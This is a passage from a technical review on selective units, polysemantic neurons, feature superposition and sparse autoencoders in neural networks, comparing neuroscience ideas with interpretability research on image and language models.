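The localists' main prediction came from the superposition catastrophe. Suppose a network represents a three-letter word by turning on one unit for each letter in its position. "Pin" and "bat" together turn on six units: P and B in first position, I and A in second, and N and T in third. "Pan" and "bit" turn on the same six units, as do "pit" and "ban", and "pat" and "bin", so the pattern doesn't show which pair was present. Using one unit per word would avoid the ambiguity. The letter units here are perfectly selective for letters, so a code can be localist for letters and still leave words ambiguous.

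A distributed code can avoid the problem if its units take graded values. Suppose each of 300 words has a random pattern of +1s and −1s over 200 units, and a network stores a list of seven words by adding their patterns. To check whether a word is on the list, a readout takes the dot product of the summed pattern and that word's pattern. Words on the list score 200 on average. Other words score 0 on average, with a standard deviation of about 37 due to crosstalk. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore the square root of 200/7, or about 5.3. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017) derives this square-root rule for a broad class of models. With a threshold of 125, the readout would identify all seven words and no others for about 80% of lists, although no unit is selective for any word or letter.

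### Networks that remember lists of words

In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014), Bowers, Vankov and colleagues tested what a network learns. Martin describes the experiment in detail in *Selectivity in Neural Networks* (2021). They gave a recurrent network with 200 intermediate units a list of 1, 3, 5 or 7 three-letter words, one word at a time, from a vocabulary of either 30 or 300. The network then had to turn on the output units for all the words in the list at once, regardless of their order.

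The researchers scored a unit's selectivity for a letter by taking its lowest activation across words containing the letter and subtracting its highest activation across all other words. For example, if a unit's lowest activation for words with an N is 0.9 and its highest for other words is 0.3, its score for N is 0.6. They scored selectivity for whole words in the same way and called a unit localist if its score exceeded 0.5.

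With the small vocabulary, many units became selective for single words. In the hardest condition, an average of 21 of the 30 words had a unit of their own. With the large vocabulary, which had more words than the network had units, the selective units stood for letters instead. Networks trained on one word at a time had no letter units, those trained on lists of three words had an average of 6, and those trained on lists of five or seven had 28.

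The researchers concluded that networks learn selective units to escape the superposition catastrophe, and that the cortex may have selective cells for the same reason, since it has to hold several things in short-term memory. The increase in selective units with list length is good evidence for the claim about networks, because a single word cannot produce an ambiguous blend. But letter units can't solve the problem by themselves, as the example of "pin" and "bat" shows. Three words with no letters in common give three choices for each position, which makes 27 possible words, 24 of them wrong. The vocabulary contained 300 of the 1,000 words that its letters could form, so it would include about seven of the wrong ones. Accuracy on lists of three was still 95%, so other units must have carried much of the information. On lists of seven it was only 20%, so the networks with the most letter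 units had not escaped the catastrophe.

The second experiment in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information* (Bowers, Vankov and colleagues, 2015) required networks to recall the words in order. This time selective units appeared only in networks trained on lists from the large vocabulary, averaging 12.4 units above 0.5 in five repetitions. Networks trained on lists from the small vocabulary developed none, yet learned to recall six familiar words about half the time, so holding several words at once was not enough to produce selective units.

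These networks failed almost completely on new words, however, whereas those with letter units did very well. Bowers and colleagues inferred that localist units can help a network to generalise, contrary to the usual view that this requires a distributed code. The larger vocabulary also gave the network more examples of how letters combine, but this doesn't fully explain the difference, because a network trained on the small vocabulary one word at a time got 81% of new words right with a distributed code. This suggests that distributed codes have trouble with new words mainly when several are present at once.

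### The connectionists' reply and a failed replication

In an earlier exchange with Bowers, Plaut and McClelland argued that connectionism is not committed to unselective units, because a network learns whatever code its task requires. Tasks in which similar inputs need similar outputs should produce dense activity, which supports generalisation, while arbitrary tasks should produce sparser activity, which avoids interference. Selective units would then be one possible result of learning and would not refute connectionism. Bowers (2017), in *Parallel Distributed Processing Theory in the Age of Deep Networks*, replied that if networks learn the codes that work, localist codes must have computational advantages in some conditions. The two positions are compatible, so what matters is how common those conditions are.

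Martin, who worked with Bowers, could not replicate the 2014 result. No trained unit scored above 0.5, longer lists did not produce more selective units, and the larger vocabulary produced fewer of both kinds. Long short-term memory networks, which are recurrent networks with gates that control what each unit retains, gave the clearest results. They recalled 98% of seven-word lists from the large vocabulary perfectly, yet no unit separated the words containing any given letter from all the others. A network can therefore hold seven words at once without selective units, as the calculation with random patterns suggests.

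Martin also found that training made little difference to the number of selective units. With large random starting weights like those in the original experiment, an average of about 20 units per network scored at least 0.1 for some word before training, and about 22 did afterwards. One untrained unit scored 0.498. Some selective units may therefore be due to chance in the starting weights.

Such accidents probably don't explain the original letter units, because a unit is very unlikely to separate 30 words that share a letter from 270 others by chance. The replication also used a different learning method, because networks with the original training settings would not learn in Martin's software. Holding several items at once may encourage selective units under some training settings, but it doesn't require them.

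How units respond to their input also matters. Bowers cites a 1995 study by Berkeley and colleagues that found some localist units in networks whose units responded only to a middle range of total input, but none in networks whose units used the standard S-shaped function, which keeps rising as the input increases.

Units also tend to be more selective when the members of a category are similar. Martin trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, then mixed up the examples of some digits so that their labels became arbitrary. This made units less selective for those categories. Adding a few pixels that marked a digit's category made units more selective for it. This makes sense because a unit that responds to one member of a category will tend to respond to others that look like it. In related experiments with artificial data, arbitrary tasks produced sparser activity, as Plaut and McClelland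 had predicted, but units were less selective for categories. A sparse code therefore need not have units that stand for the categories the network is learning.

### Rotating the axes of an image network

Early results from image networks were more encouraging for people who wanted to interpret single units. In 2017, David Bau and colleagues introduced Network Dissection, which compares units with labelled parts of images. It applies to convolutional networks, in which each unit scans the whole image and produces a map of where it is active. The method divides the area where the unit's active region and the labelled concept overlap by the total area the two cover together. A unit counts as a detector for the concept if the result exceeds 0.04.

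They also rotated the axes of a layer and repeated the test. Fewer of the new axes matched a concept, although a rotated layer contains the same information. The network's own units therefore had a special relation to concepts that people can name, as the face cells in Higgins and colleagues' monkeys did. One likely reason is that a network applies its fixed function to each unit separately, so axes are not interchangeable during training. Khosla and colleagues found axes common to different networks, which also suggests that some axes are special.

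However, the threshold for calling a unit a detector is lenient. If a unit is active over 100 pixels, lamps cover 100 pixels, and the two areas share 8, the score is 8/192, or just over 0.04. The unit would count as a lamp detector although 92% of its activity lies outside the lamps. This casts more doubt on the claim that any particular unit detects lamps than on the comparison between the original and rotated axes, since the same threshold applied to both.

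### How the measure changes the answer

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared several measures of selectivity on the same 5,210 units in AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The table shows the results for one unit that seemed to detect monarch butterflies.

| Measure | Result |
| --- | --- |
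| Monarchs among the 60 images that activate the unit most | 98% |
| Difference between its average activation for monarchs and for other images, divided by their sum | 0.92 |
| Highest value of (share of monarchs above a threshold) − (share of other images above it) | 0.82 |
| Images above that threshold that are not monarchs | about 99% |
| Monarchs that are among the top 60 images | 5% |

By the first measure, the unit easily passes the 75% standard that Zhou and colleagues set in 2015 for an object detector. But that measure leaves out the other 95% of monarchs, including 72 that did not activate the unit at all.

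The second measure, which Morcos and colleagues used in 2018, can be high even if most of the images that activate a unit are outside its supposed category. For example, a unit might have an activation of 10 for half the images in one category and for 1% of all other images, and zero for the rest. Its average activation is then 5 for that category and 0.1 for other images, which gives a score of 0.96. With 1,000 categories of equal size, only about 5% of the images that activate the unit belong to that category.

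No unit in Gale and colleagues' sample met Bowers's standard, which requires every member of a category to activate the unit more than any non-member does. For the unit that came closest, only 8% of monarch butterfly images activated it more than every non-monarch image did. Three units in newer networks, each the best bus detector according to Network Dissection, were no more selective.

The 99% in the table partly reflects how rare monarchs are. A unit that responds to 94% of monarchs and 12% of other images also scores 0.82 on the third measure. In Gale and colleagues' set of 721,536 images, which included 1,241 monarchs, about 99% of its responses would be false alarms. If half the images were monarchs, only 11% would be. The stricter figure, 99%, is the right one for testing Bowers's theory, because any one familiar thing is a small share of what a person sees. The third measure is more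 useful for describing what a unit contributes to a pattern, since it doesn't depend on how common the category is.

Bowers, one of Gale's co-authors, had written in 2017 that deep networks often learn localist representations, citing dozens of studies. The result qualified that view. Gale and colleagues suggest that image classifiers may lack localist units because they process one image at a time and so never face the superposition catastrophe. They acknowledge that the networks that did learn such units were also far smaller. Martin's failed replication makes the explanation less convincing.

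### Units that respond to pictures and names

In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI studied CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions, and found units that looked more like human concept cells. One unit responded to photographs of spiders, images of the word "spider" and drawings of Spider-Man. They compared such units with the human cell that responded to photographs of Halle Berry and to her written name.

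Training on captions probably explains this invariance. A photograph of a spider and a picture of the word "spider" look very different, but they tend to have similar captions, so the network benefits from treating them alike. Invariance to the form of a stimulus can arise even when training doesn't require the network to hold several items at once.

Like concept cells, these units can also respond to things associated with their main subject. A unit that responded most strongly to Donald Trump also responded weakly to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence, much as the Jennifer Aniston cell responded to her co-star. The spider unit might represent a broad idea connected with spiders, but it doesn't single out either the animal or the superhero. Goh and colleagues' comparison is therefore better evidence for invariance than for units that each stand for one thing.

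The link between words and pictures also affected how CLIP classified images. When an apple had a label reading "iPod" stuck on it, CLIP classified it as an iPod. This shows that the network uses written words to identify objects, but it doesn't show how much any single unit contributes.

### Deleting selective units

Deleting a unit tests its contribution more directly. Martin describes how Morcos and colleagues deleted units from three image networks and measured how much overall accuracy fell. In two of the networks, a unit's selectivity was not significantly related to the drop in accuracy. In the third, deleting more selective units tended to reduce accuracy less (a correlation of −0.43), mainly in the early layers. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective units might be a misleading way to understand a network.

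Zhou and colleagues replied later in 2018 that overall accuracy is the wrong measure, since a unit specialised for one category out of hundreds can have only a small effect on it. They found that deleting a unit often sharply reduced accuracy on a few categories without affecting the rest. For 38% of units, they could predict from the unit's selectivity scores which category would lose the most accuracy, a much higher rate than expected by chance.

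Martin then tested this in a smaller network with ten categories. For only 16 to 19% of its 704 units, depending on the measure, the category that was impaired most was also the one the unit was most selective for, compared with 10% by chance. Selectivity therefore gives some information about what units do, but it is a poor guide to what any particular unit does.

High selectivity also didn't make a unit more important in the networks that recalled words in order. Bowers and colleagues deleted each of the 29 units that turned on for a letter. On average, the network then failed on 25% of words containing that letter and almost none of the others. Deleting one of the 14 units with selectivity scores of at least 0.5 caused failures on an average of 16% of the relevant words, compared with 33% for the 15 less selective units. Deleting one unit for the letter I with a score of 0.99 caused no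 failures, while deleting another with a score of 0.42 caused the network to fail on every word with an I.

Duplicate units explain some of the harmless deletions. When one of the two units for I was deleted, the other could have taken over, and localists have always allowed for spare copies. But the network had only one selective unit for X, with a score of 0.86, and deleting it did no damage either. Less selective units must have carried enough information about X to replace it.

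However, a network may still use a unit whose deletion is harmless. Martin describes a 2017 study in which Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in product reviews. One of its 4,096 units was enough to classify reviews as positive or negative with 92% accuracy, and fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network write positive or negative reviews. But when Donnelly and Roegiest deleted the equivalent unit from their own version, accuracy at judging reviews fell only slightly. The unit could control the network's output even though other units carried the same information.

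In other cases, a selective unit is hard to replace. Lakretz and colleagues (2019) found units in a language model that tracked whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural. Deleting them impaired the model's choice of verb form when another noun came between the subject and the verb, as in "the boy near the cars greets the girl", but not when the verb came right after the subject.

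## Which arguments about shared units apply to polysemantic neurons?

A unit that tracks whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural has a function that people can describe in a few words. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that such units seem to be rare in large language models. Many neurons in these models are polysemantic, so a single neuron might respond to both legal contracts and recipes.

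Polysemantic neurons make it hard to work out from the weights what a network computes. Suppose one neuron responds to cats and cars, and has a strong positive weight to a neuron in the next layer that responds to pets and wheels. The weight might link cats to pets, cars to wheels, or both. Other neurons might cancel links that make no sense, such as cats to wheels. If each neuron responded to five features (properties of the input that the network represents), one weight could reflect any of 25 links.

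Elhage and colleagues are also concerned about safety. If every neuron stood for one feature, researchers could list a model's features by going through its neurons, then check which computations involve, say, deception. Polysemantic neurons prevent this, and they also make it harder to change one behaviour without changing another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes this second problem in its definition, calling a neuron polysemantic if two distinct concepts both activate it strongly and interfering with those activations affects the model's behaviour related to both.

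### Two features on one dimension

Elhage and colleagues explain polysemantic neurons with the feature superposition hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a layer represents features as directions in its activation space, and it can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting the directions overlap. A space with 1,000 dimensions can hold only 1,000 directions at right angles to each other, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. This overlap causes interference, because a readout along one feature's direction also picks up a little of any other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. If features are rarely active, there is little interference at any one time, and a nonlinear readout can remove much of it. When features outnumber neurons, they cannot each have their own neuron, so some neurons will be polysemantic.

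The smallest example has one neuron and two features, each either 0 or 1. The features have weights of +1 and −1, so the neuron's activation is h = f₁ − f₂. A rectified readout estimates the first feature as h and the second as −h, replacing negative values with zero. The table compares this readout with the best linear one when each feature is independently active 1% of the time.

| Active features | h | Rectified readout of f₁ and f₂ | Best linear readout of f₁ and f₂ |
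| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| neither | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01, 0.01 |
| first only | 1 | 1, 0 | 0.51, −0.49 |
| second only | −1 | 0, 1 | −0.49, 0.51 |
| both | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01, 0.01 |

The rectified readout is exactly right in the first three cases. When both features are active, the result is a small superposition catastrophe. The features cancel, so h is the same as when neither is active, and no readout can tell the two cases apart.

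Shi and colleagues calculate the size of this error. If each feature is active with probability p, the rectified readout accounts for a share of 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is 99% when p is 0.01 and 89% when p is 0.1. The linear readout accounts for half the variance however rare the features are, so the rectified readout does better only when p is below one third. The network could instead use the neuron only for the first feature and always predict the average for the second. At p = 0.01, this would produce about fifty times as much squared error as sharing does.

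Ordinary training produces such solutions. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions and recover them with a rectified readout. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two opposite pairs like the +1 and −1 above. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. In another experiment, a network with 40 neurons was trained to compute the absolute values of 100 features. Each neuron served one feature when the features were always active, but every neuron was highly polysemantic when each feature was active only one time in a thousand.

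*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) proves when a rectified readout with a suitable threshold can identify exactly which of n on-off features are active in d neurons. If the features' directions are well spread, the readout almost always succeeds when the number of active features is at most on the order of d/log n. The paper guarantees success for every possible set of active features only up to about √d active features.

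These results show that training can produce feature superposition. It is still unclear whether large models rely on it, because their features are unknown.

### How the older ideas differ

Coarse coding, superposed storage and nonlinear mixed selectivity also use units or weights for several purposes, but they differ from feature superposition in what overlaps and why.

| Idea | What overlaps | What is active at once | Readout | What sharing gains |
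| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coarse coding | Nearby values of a variable | One value, or a few well-separated ones | Anything that can tell patterns apart | Precision |
| Superposed storage | Memories, in the weights | One cue, while every memory stays in the weights | Weighted sum, sometimes with a threshold | Recall from partial cues and transfer between similar items |
| Nonlinear mixed selectivity | Task variables | Every variable, on every trial | Weighted sum with a threshold | More possible classifications |
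| Feature superposition | Features, often unrelated | A few features out of many | Weighted sum with rectification | More features than dimensions |

In coarse coding, values with overlapping codes are similar, so confusing them is a small mistake, and what a network learns about one usefully carries over to the other. In feature superposition, overlap does the least harm between features that rarely occur together, and these may have nothing else in common. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of marine biology and abstract algebra, where carrying over what was learned about one to the other would be an error.

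Ivanov and colleagues contrast this with features that share dimensions because they are related. For example, a model might represent the days of the week in one small subspace whose shape reflects their order. *Semantically-correlated memories in a dense associative model* (2024) notes that related memories in the brain typically share much of the same physical substrate. Hinton and colleagues' argument that overlap helps generalisation applies to this kind of sharing. A polysemantic neuron could result from either kind of sharing, so finding one doesn't show whether the overlap is useful.

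We also can't infer from coarse coding's gain in accuracy how many features a layer can use. Hinton and colleagues counted every change in the pattern of active units as a gain, regardless of the computation needed to read it. The next layer of a network can only compute weighted sums and rectify them, so it may not be able to use every such change. However, coarse coding and feature superposition both fail when too much is present at once.

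Superposed storage and feature superposition involve almost the same arithmetic. Crosstalk in the linear associator and interference between features are both sums of unwanted items, each multiplied by its overlap with the item being read. However, every memory is always present in the weights, while most features are inactive at any given time.

This has a large effect on capacity. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons and 10,000 features with random directions, and ten features are active with a value of 1. Interference then has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so an inactive feature will exceed a threshold of 0.5 about once in 350 inputs. If a linear associator with 1,000 input units stores 10,000 random pairs, its crosstalk has a standard deviation of about 3.2, much larger than the correct output of 1 or −1. The known limits on how many memories such a network can store therefore don't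 limit how many features a layer can represent. Interference in the layer depends on how many features are active together. With 50 active instead of ten, more than 100 inactive features would exceed the same threshold on a typical input.

The word "superposition" adds to the confusion because van Gelder's clearest example of it was a network's weights. Elhage and colleagues distinguish their hypothesis from "model level" superposition, in which one set of parameters holds several independent networks. Model-level superposition is closer to superposed storage, and the researchers who studied it in 2019 were also trying to prevent catastrophic forgetting.

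### Mixed selectivity is a different question

Polysemanticity is most often compared to mixed selectivity. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats mixed selectivity as neuroscience's usual name for polysemanticity, and *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) lists the two as parallel concepts. They are similar as descriptions of single neurons, since both mean that a neuron responds to more than one thing.

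The theories behind them, however, address different problems. Shi and colleagues point out that the case for mixed selectivity concerns how many dimensions a population's activity has across the conditions of a task, while feature superposition concerns how many features a layer of fixed width can hold. The nonlinear neuron that let the mouse match fruit to breath spread two variables over three dimensions, whereas the +1 and −1 code puts two variables into one dimension. The neuron in the mouse example also fires to a combination (strawberry on the breath and a strawberry in front of it), while a typical polysemantic neuron fires to any one of several things.

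Evidence for mixed selectivity is therefore weak evidence for feature superposition. Rigotti and colleagues recorded 237 prefrontal neurons in monkeys performing a task with 24 conditions, so there were enough neurons to represent the task without compressing it into fewer dimensions. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) nevertheless cites mixed selectivity in brains and artificial networks as a reason to assume that both use superposition. It acknowledges contrary evidence, including the similar tuning of face cells across individuals and species, which suggests that some prominent features have dedicated neurons.

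The arguments against mixing don't apply directly to polysemantic neurons either. Shi and colleagues note that the loss Orhan and Ma found when neurons average two stimuli resembles interference. But Orhan and Ma assumed that every stimulus has a value on every trial, and they did not analyse a rectified readout that filters out small amounts of interference. If f₁ and f₂ could take any values at the same time, h would give only their difference. The +1 and −1 code works because at least one of them is almost always zero.

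### Polysemantic neurons without a shortage of dimensions

A network can have polysemantic neurons even when it has a dimension for every feature. For example, the rotated neurons for age and smiling each respond to both properties, but the two directions are still at right angles and do not interfere. For this reason, Shi and colleagues define superposition by the overlap between feature directions and by how well a readout can recover the features, not by the responses of single neurons.

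Rotation is a more plausible explanation in some parts of a network than in others. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Nothing about the residual stream makes its axes special, so there is no reason to expect features to line up with them. Inside a layer, the network applies a fixed function to each neuron separately. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis and think it makes features more likely to line up with neurons, though it doesn't guarantee it. Mixing is more likely where nothing favours alignment. *Low-Dimensional Manifolds Support Multiplexed Integrations in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) reports networks whose units mixed several quantities, although the task didn't favour mixing, because mixed arrangements were much more likely than pure ones.

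Chance can also produce polysemantic neurons in a privileged basis. Lecomte and colleagues showed that random starting weights can push several features towards the same neuron, and *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) notes that this happens even when neurons outnumber features. For example, if 100 features were each assigned at random to one of 1,000 neurons, about five pairs of features would share a neuron. Another possible cause is noise during training. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), noise can lead a network to spread each feature over several neurons, which then each help represent several features.

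Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. Barez and colleagues still describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis and say that polysemantic neurons alone don't establish it.

The strongest general argument for superposition is a version of Feldman's objection that the brain has too few neurons to give each combination of properties its own. Elhage and colleagues observe that language models contain information about people who are only modestly famous, and that there are presumably more such people than neurons. So a model can't have a separate neuron for each person, but this doesn't show that any one layer has a separate direction for each, because the model could identify people by combinations of fewer features, such as occupation, nationality and parts of the name. To show superposition in a particular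 layer, researchers would have to recover more features from it than it has dimensions.

### Naming a neuron after its strongest inputs

Researchers often label a neuron by the inputs that activate it most, and the warnings about labelling concept cells from a few dozen pictures apply to this method too. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested it on the language model BERT, using 624,712 sentences from four collections. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from one Wikipedia collection, they described events on particular dates, and among sentences from novels, the top sentences fit neither theme.

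Two annotators then looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a neuron had selected them. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets made up of the sentences that most activated a neuron, and in 14% of random sets. But they also found one in 82% of the sets made up of the sentences furthest along a random direction in the activation space. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so that the sentences at the far end of almost any direction resemble each other. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, so the sentences at the far end differ from one collection to another.

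A coherent list of top examples is therefore poor evidence that a neuron has a special role. But the comparison with random directions may count less against neurons inside a layer. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied the final layer's output, which is part of the residual stream, and there is little reason to expect the residual stream's axes to be special. In image networks, Bau and colleagues found that a layer's own axes matched nameable concepts more often than rotated axes did.

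Two problems with recordings from patients largely disappear in artificial networks. Researchers can record every neuron, so they don't miss any that are silent. They can also test far more inputs. A cell that ignores 100 pictures might still respond to about 1% of what a person knows. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) checked for silence over 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words). By the same calculation, a unit that stayed silent throughout would respond to only about one token in 10 million. But more inputs help only if they are varied and researchers look beyond those that activate a neuron most strongly. From the 164,246 Quora questions alone, researchers would have given neuron 221 a confident but misleading label.

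Elhage and colleagues found that many neurons in their small networks had a large weight for one "primary" feature and smaller weights for others. This pattern makes top examples especially misleading. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 1 for feature A and 0.3 for each of B and C, and the three features are equally common and rarely occur together. Its strongest activations all come from A, but about two thirds of the inputs that activate it don't contain A.

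The dispute about grandmother cells also applies to this neuron. By Bowers's definition it could stand for A, because a threshold of 0.7 picks out A even when B and C occur together. Someone who counts every feature with a nonzero weight would call it polysemantic. It is hard to find out which threshold the rest of the system uses in a brain, but in a network researchers can inspect the outgoing weights and change the activation to see what happens. If the next layer passes on the 0.3 that B produces, the label "A neuron" is incomplete.

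Measures of polysemanticity can also count neurons as polysemantic when they are not. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) selected the 30% of neurons in the language model GPT-2 that were most active for each category of text. The selections for positive and negative film reviews overlapped by more than 60%, and the paper treats the shared neurons as polysemantic. But a neuron that responded only to film reviews would be in both selections, as would one that was highly active on all text. Two random selections of this size would overlap by about 30%. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) avoids part of this problem by measuring how selective a neuron is for a concept as well as how salient it is.

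### Energy, damage and noise

One argument for sparse coding in the brain is that spikes use energy. In an ordinary artificial layer, the computer evaluates every neuron for every input, so a neuron that outputs zero uses about as much energy as an active one. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect training to favour sparse activity. It applies better to mixture-of-experts models, which run only some blocks of neurons for each input. Elhage and colleagues predicted that these models would have less superposition, because splitting a polysemantic neuron into several specialised ones adds little computation if most of them don't run. Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this prediction.

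Researchers can add an artificial penalty for activity. In Elhage and colleagues' small networks, penalising total activation removed superposition but made the networks less accurate. Such a penalty does not always limit each neuron to one feature, though. In Lecomte and colleagues' models, it could preserve cases where features shared a neuron by accident.

Arguments from cell death apply even less well to artificial networks. Artificial neurons don't die, and a stored copy of a network keeps all its weights, so a network doesn't need spare copies of a unit or graceful degradation unless its training includes random failures. Researchers still delete units to learn what they contribute, but a network's tolerance of such deletions is weak evidence of why it developed its code.

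The same stimulus produces a different number of spikes in a brain cell each time, whereas a trained network's activations are normally the same whenever it processes the same input. Calculations of the best tuning width for noisy neurons therefore don't apply to the network. Without noise, one neuron could store two on-off features unambiguously. If its activation were f₁ + 2f₂, the four combinations would give 0, 1, 2 and 3. But a readout for f₁ would have to be on at 1, off at 2 and on again at 3, and a single rectified unit can't do this because its output only rises or only falls as its input increases. Sharing a neuron causes interference in such a network because the next layer's readout is simple. This interference can look like noise, but averaging over repeated presentations of the same input, as experimenters do with recorded cells, would not reduce it.

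## Does the record of sparse coding support dictionary learning on model activations?

Polysemantic neurons make it hard to list a model's features neuron by neuron, so many researchers use dictionary learning, which looks for a set of directions such that each activation vector is approximately a weighted sum of a few of them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to express another network's activations in this way. Barez and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders build directly on decades of work in sparse coding. The best-known success of that work is Olshausen and Field's set of filters for natural images, but describing images well is different from finding the directions a network uses.

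### From images to words to language models

Researchers applied sparse coding to word vectors before they applied it to language models. A word vector is a list of numbers, often a few hundred, computed so that words with similar uses have similar lists. A single number in the list usually has no clear meaning. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, trace attempts to find more meaningful directions back to 1989.

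Several of these attempts used the word intrusion test, in which people see a few words that score highly on one dimension, plus one that doesn't, and try to pick out the intruder. In 2012, Murphy and colleagues found that people succeeded 46% of the time with dense vectors and 92% of the time with sparse ones. In 2015, Faruqui and colleagues reported a smaller improvement, from 57% to 71%. In 2018, Arora and colleagues applied sparse coding to words with several meanings and tested whether people could pick a word's real senses out of a list that included false ones. They also found that sparse coding made the vectors easier to interpret.

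Murphy and colleagues also used their vectors to predict people's behaviour and brain scans. The sparse vectors did about as well as the dense ones, so making the dimensions much easier to interpret did not make the vectors match brain activity noticeably better.

Yun and colleagues applied sparse coding to BERT in 2021, and two groups reported sparse autoencoders for small language models in 2023. A year later, Templeton and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders, with about 1, 4 and 34 million units, on activations from the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 units were active for each token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One unit responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text.

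About 65% of the largest autoencoder's units never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million in use. In the smallest autoencoder, only 2% were inactive. Templeton and colleagues also acknowledged that they had no rigorous way to check whether the units captured the model's own computations. Much of the research in 2025 and 2026 concerns that problem.

### The two objectives side by side

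Like Olshausen and Field's cost, Templeton and colleagues' cost for an activation vector x adds a sparseness penalty to the squared error of the reconstruction:

|x − c − Σ fᵢdᵢ|² + λ Σ fᵢ|dᵢ|.

Here fᵢ is the activation of the autoencoder's unit i, dᵢ is that unit's direction, |dᵢ| is its length and c is a constant vector. Including the length in the penalty stops the autoencoder from lowering its loss by lengthening the directions. Olshausen and Field prevented the same problem by adjusting the sizes of their basis functions.

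The two methods differ more in how they find the coefficients. Olshausen and Field's algorithm adjusts them repeatedly for every image patch while the units compete. A sparse autoencoder computes each one in a single step:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ).

The autoencoder learns the input weights wᵢ and the constant bᵢ during training, along with the directions. This is called amortised inference, because the autoencoder learns a general shortcut once instead of solving a new problem for each input. This saves a lot of computation when the data contain hundreds of millions of tokens.

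| | Sparse coding of images | Sparse autoencoder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Patches of photographs | Activations of a trained network |
| Coefficients | Positive or negative | Zero or positive |
| How it finds them | Repeated adjustment with competition | One weighted sum per unit, then rectification |
| Aim | An efficient description of the input | The directions that the network itself uses |

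### What a single pass can miss

The three directions used earlier to illustrate competition, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), also show the limits of the shortcut. The third unit should be active for an input along its own direction, (0.6, 0.8), and silent for (1.4, 0) and (0, 1.4), which are strong versions of the other two. With repeated adjustment and the same penalty as before, it is silent for both.

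No choice of weights lets a single pass do this. The input (0.6, 0.8) is three sevenths of (1.4, 0) plus four sevenths of (0, 1.4), so its weighted sum is the same mixture of the weighted sums for those two inputs. If neither of those sums is above zero, the sum for (0.6, 0.8) can't be either, so the unit must either miss its own feature or respond to another one.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a general result of this kind. They start from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from a small number of measurements. If at most K of N features are active, recovery is possible with more than roughly K × log(N/K) neurons, ignoring a constant factor. For 10,000 features with ten active at once, that is about 69 neurons, so a layer of 1,000 is more than enough. But the weighted sums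 inside a sparse autoencoder are linear functions of the neurons' activations, so they can vary in only as many independent ways as there are neurons. The paper proves that such an encoder therefore can't recover every sparse combination of two or more features, even where a better method could.

The proof doesn't show how large the errors are in practice. In simulations with eight neurons and 16 features, three of them active, the coefficients from full sparse coding matched the true ones over 10% better than a sparse autoencoder's did. The directions that sparse coding learned were also about 10% better, so a poor shortcut can distort the dictionary as well as the coefficients.

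The results on a real language model were less clear. O'Neill and colleagues fitted 16,896 directions to a 768-dimensional layer of GPT-2. They had one language model describe each unit in words and another predict from the description when the unit would be active. The median score for these predictions, from 0 to 1, was about 0.6 for both the sparse autoencoder and competitive sparse coding, and 0.83 for an autoencoder whose encoder had an extra layer. O'Neill and colleagues think their sparse coding did poorly because they had not optimised it for data on this scale.

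A more powerful encoder isn't necessarily better, though. Researchers at Anthropic chose a simple one in 2023 because they worried that a stronger one might extract features the language model doesn't use. The next layer's readout is just as simple, so it may be unable to use a feature that only a long search can find. O'Neill and colleagues reply that simple encoders are too restrictive, because several rounds of computation produce the activations. This means the activations may be complicated, but it doesn't follow that later layers can undo the complication. The limits of a single pass therefore matter more for finding the sparsest description of the activations than for finding what the network uses.

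### Exact reconstructions with the wrong directions

Even with perfect inference, a sparsity penalty can favor the wrong directions. Suppose a network represents "animal" and "dog" as perpendicular directions, both active at a strength of 1 for every dog. A dictionary with these two directions needs two units to describe a dog, and its penalty is proportional to 1 + 1 = 2. A dictionary that replaces the "dog" direction with one halfway between the two can describe a dog exactly with a single unit at an activation of 1.41, which lowers the penalty. But its "animal" unit is then active for cats and horses and inactive for dogs, and deleting the new "dog" unit would also remove the network's "animal" signal for dogs.

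Researchers call this feature absorption. The second dictionary is better if the aim is an efficient description, as it was for images, but it is wrong if the aim is to find the variables the network itself uses, even though it reconstructs everything and both of its units look easy to label.

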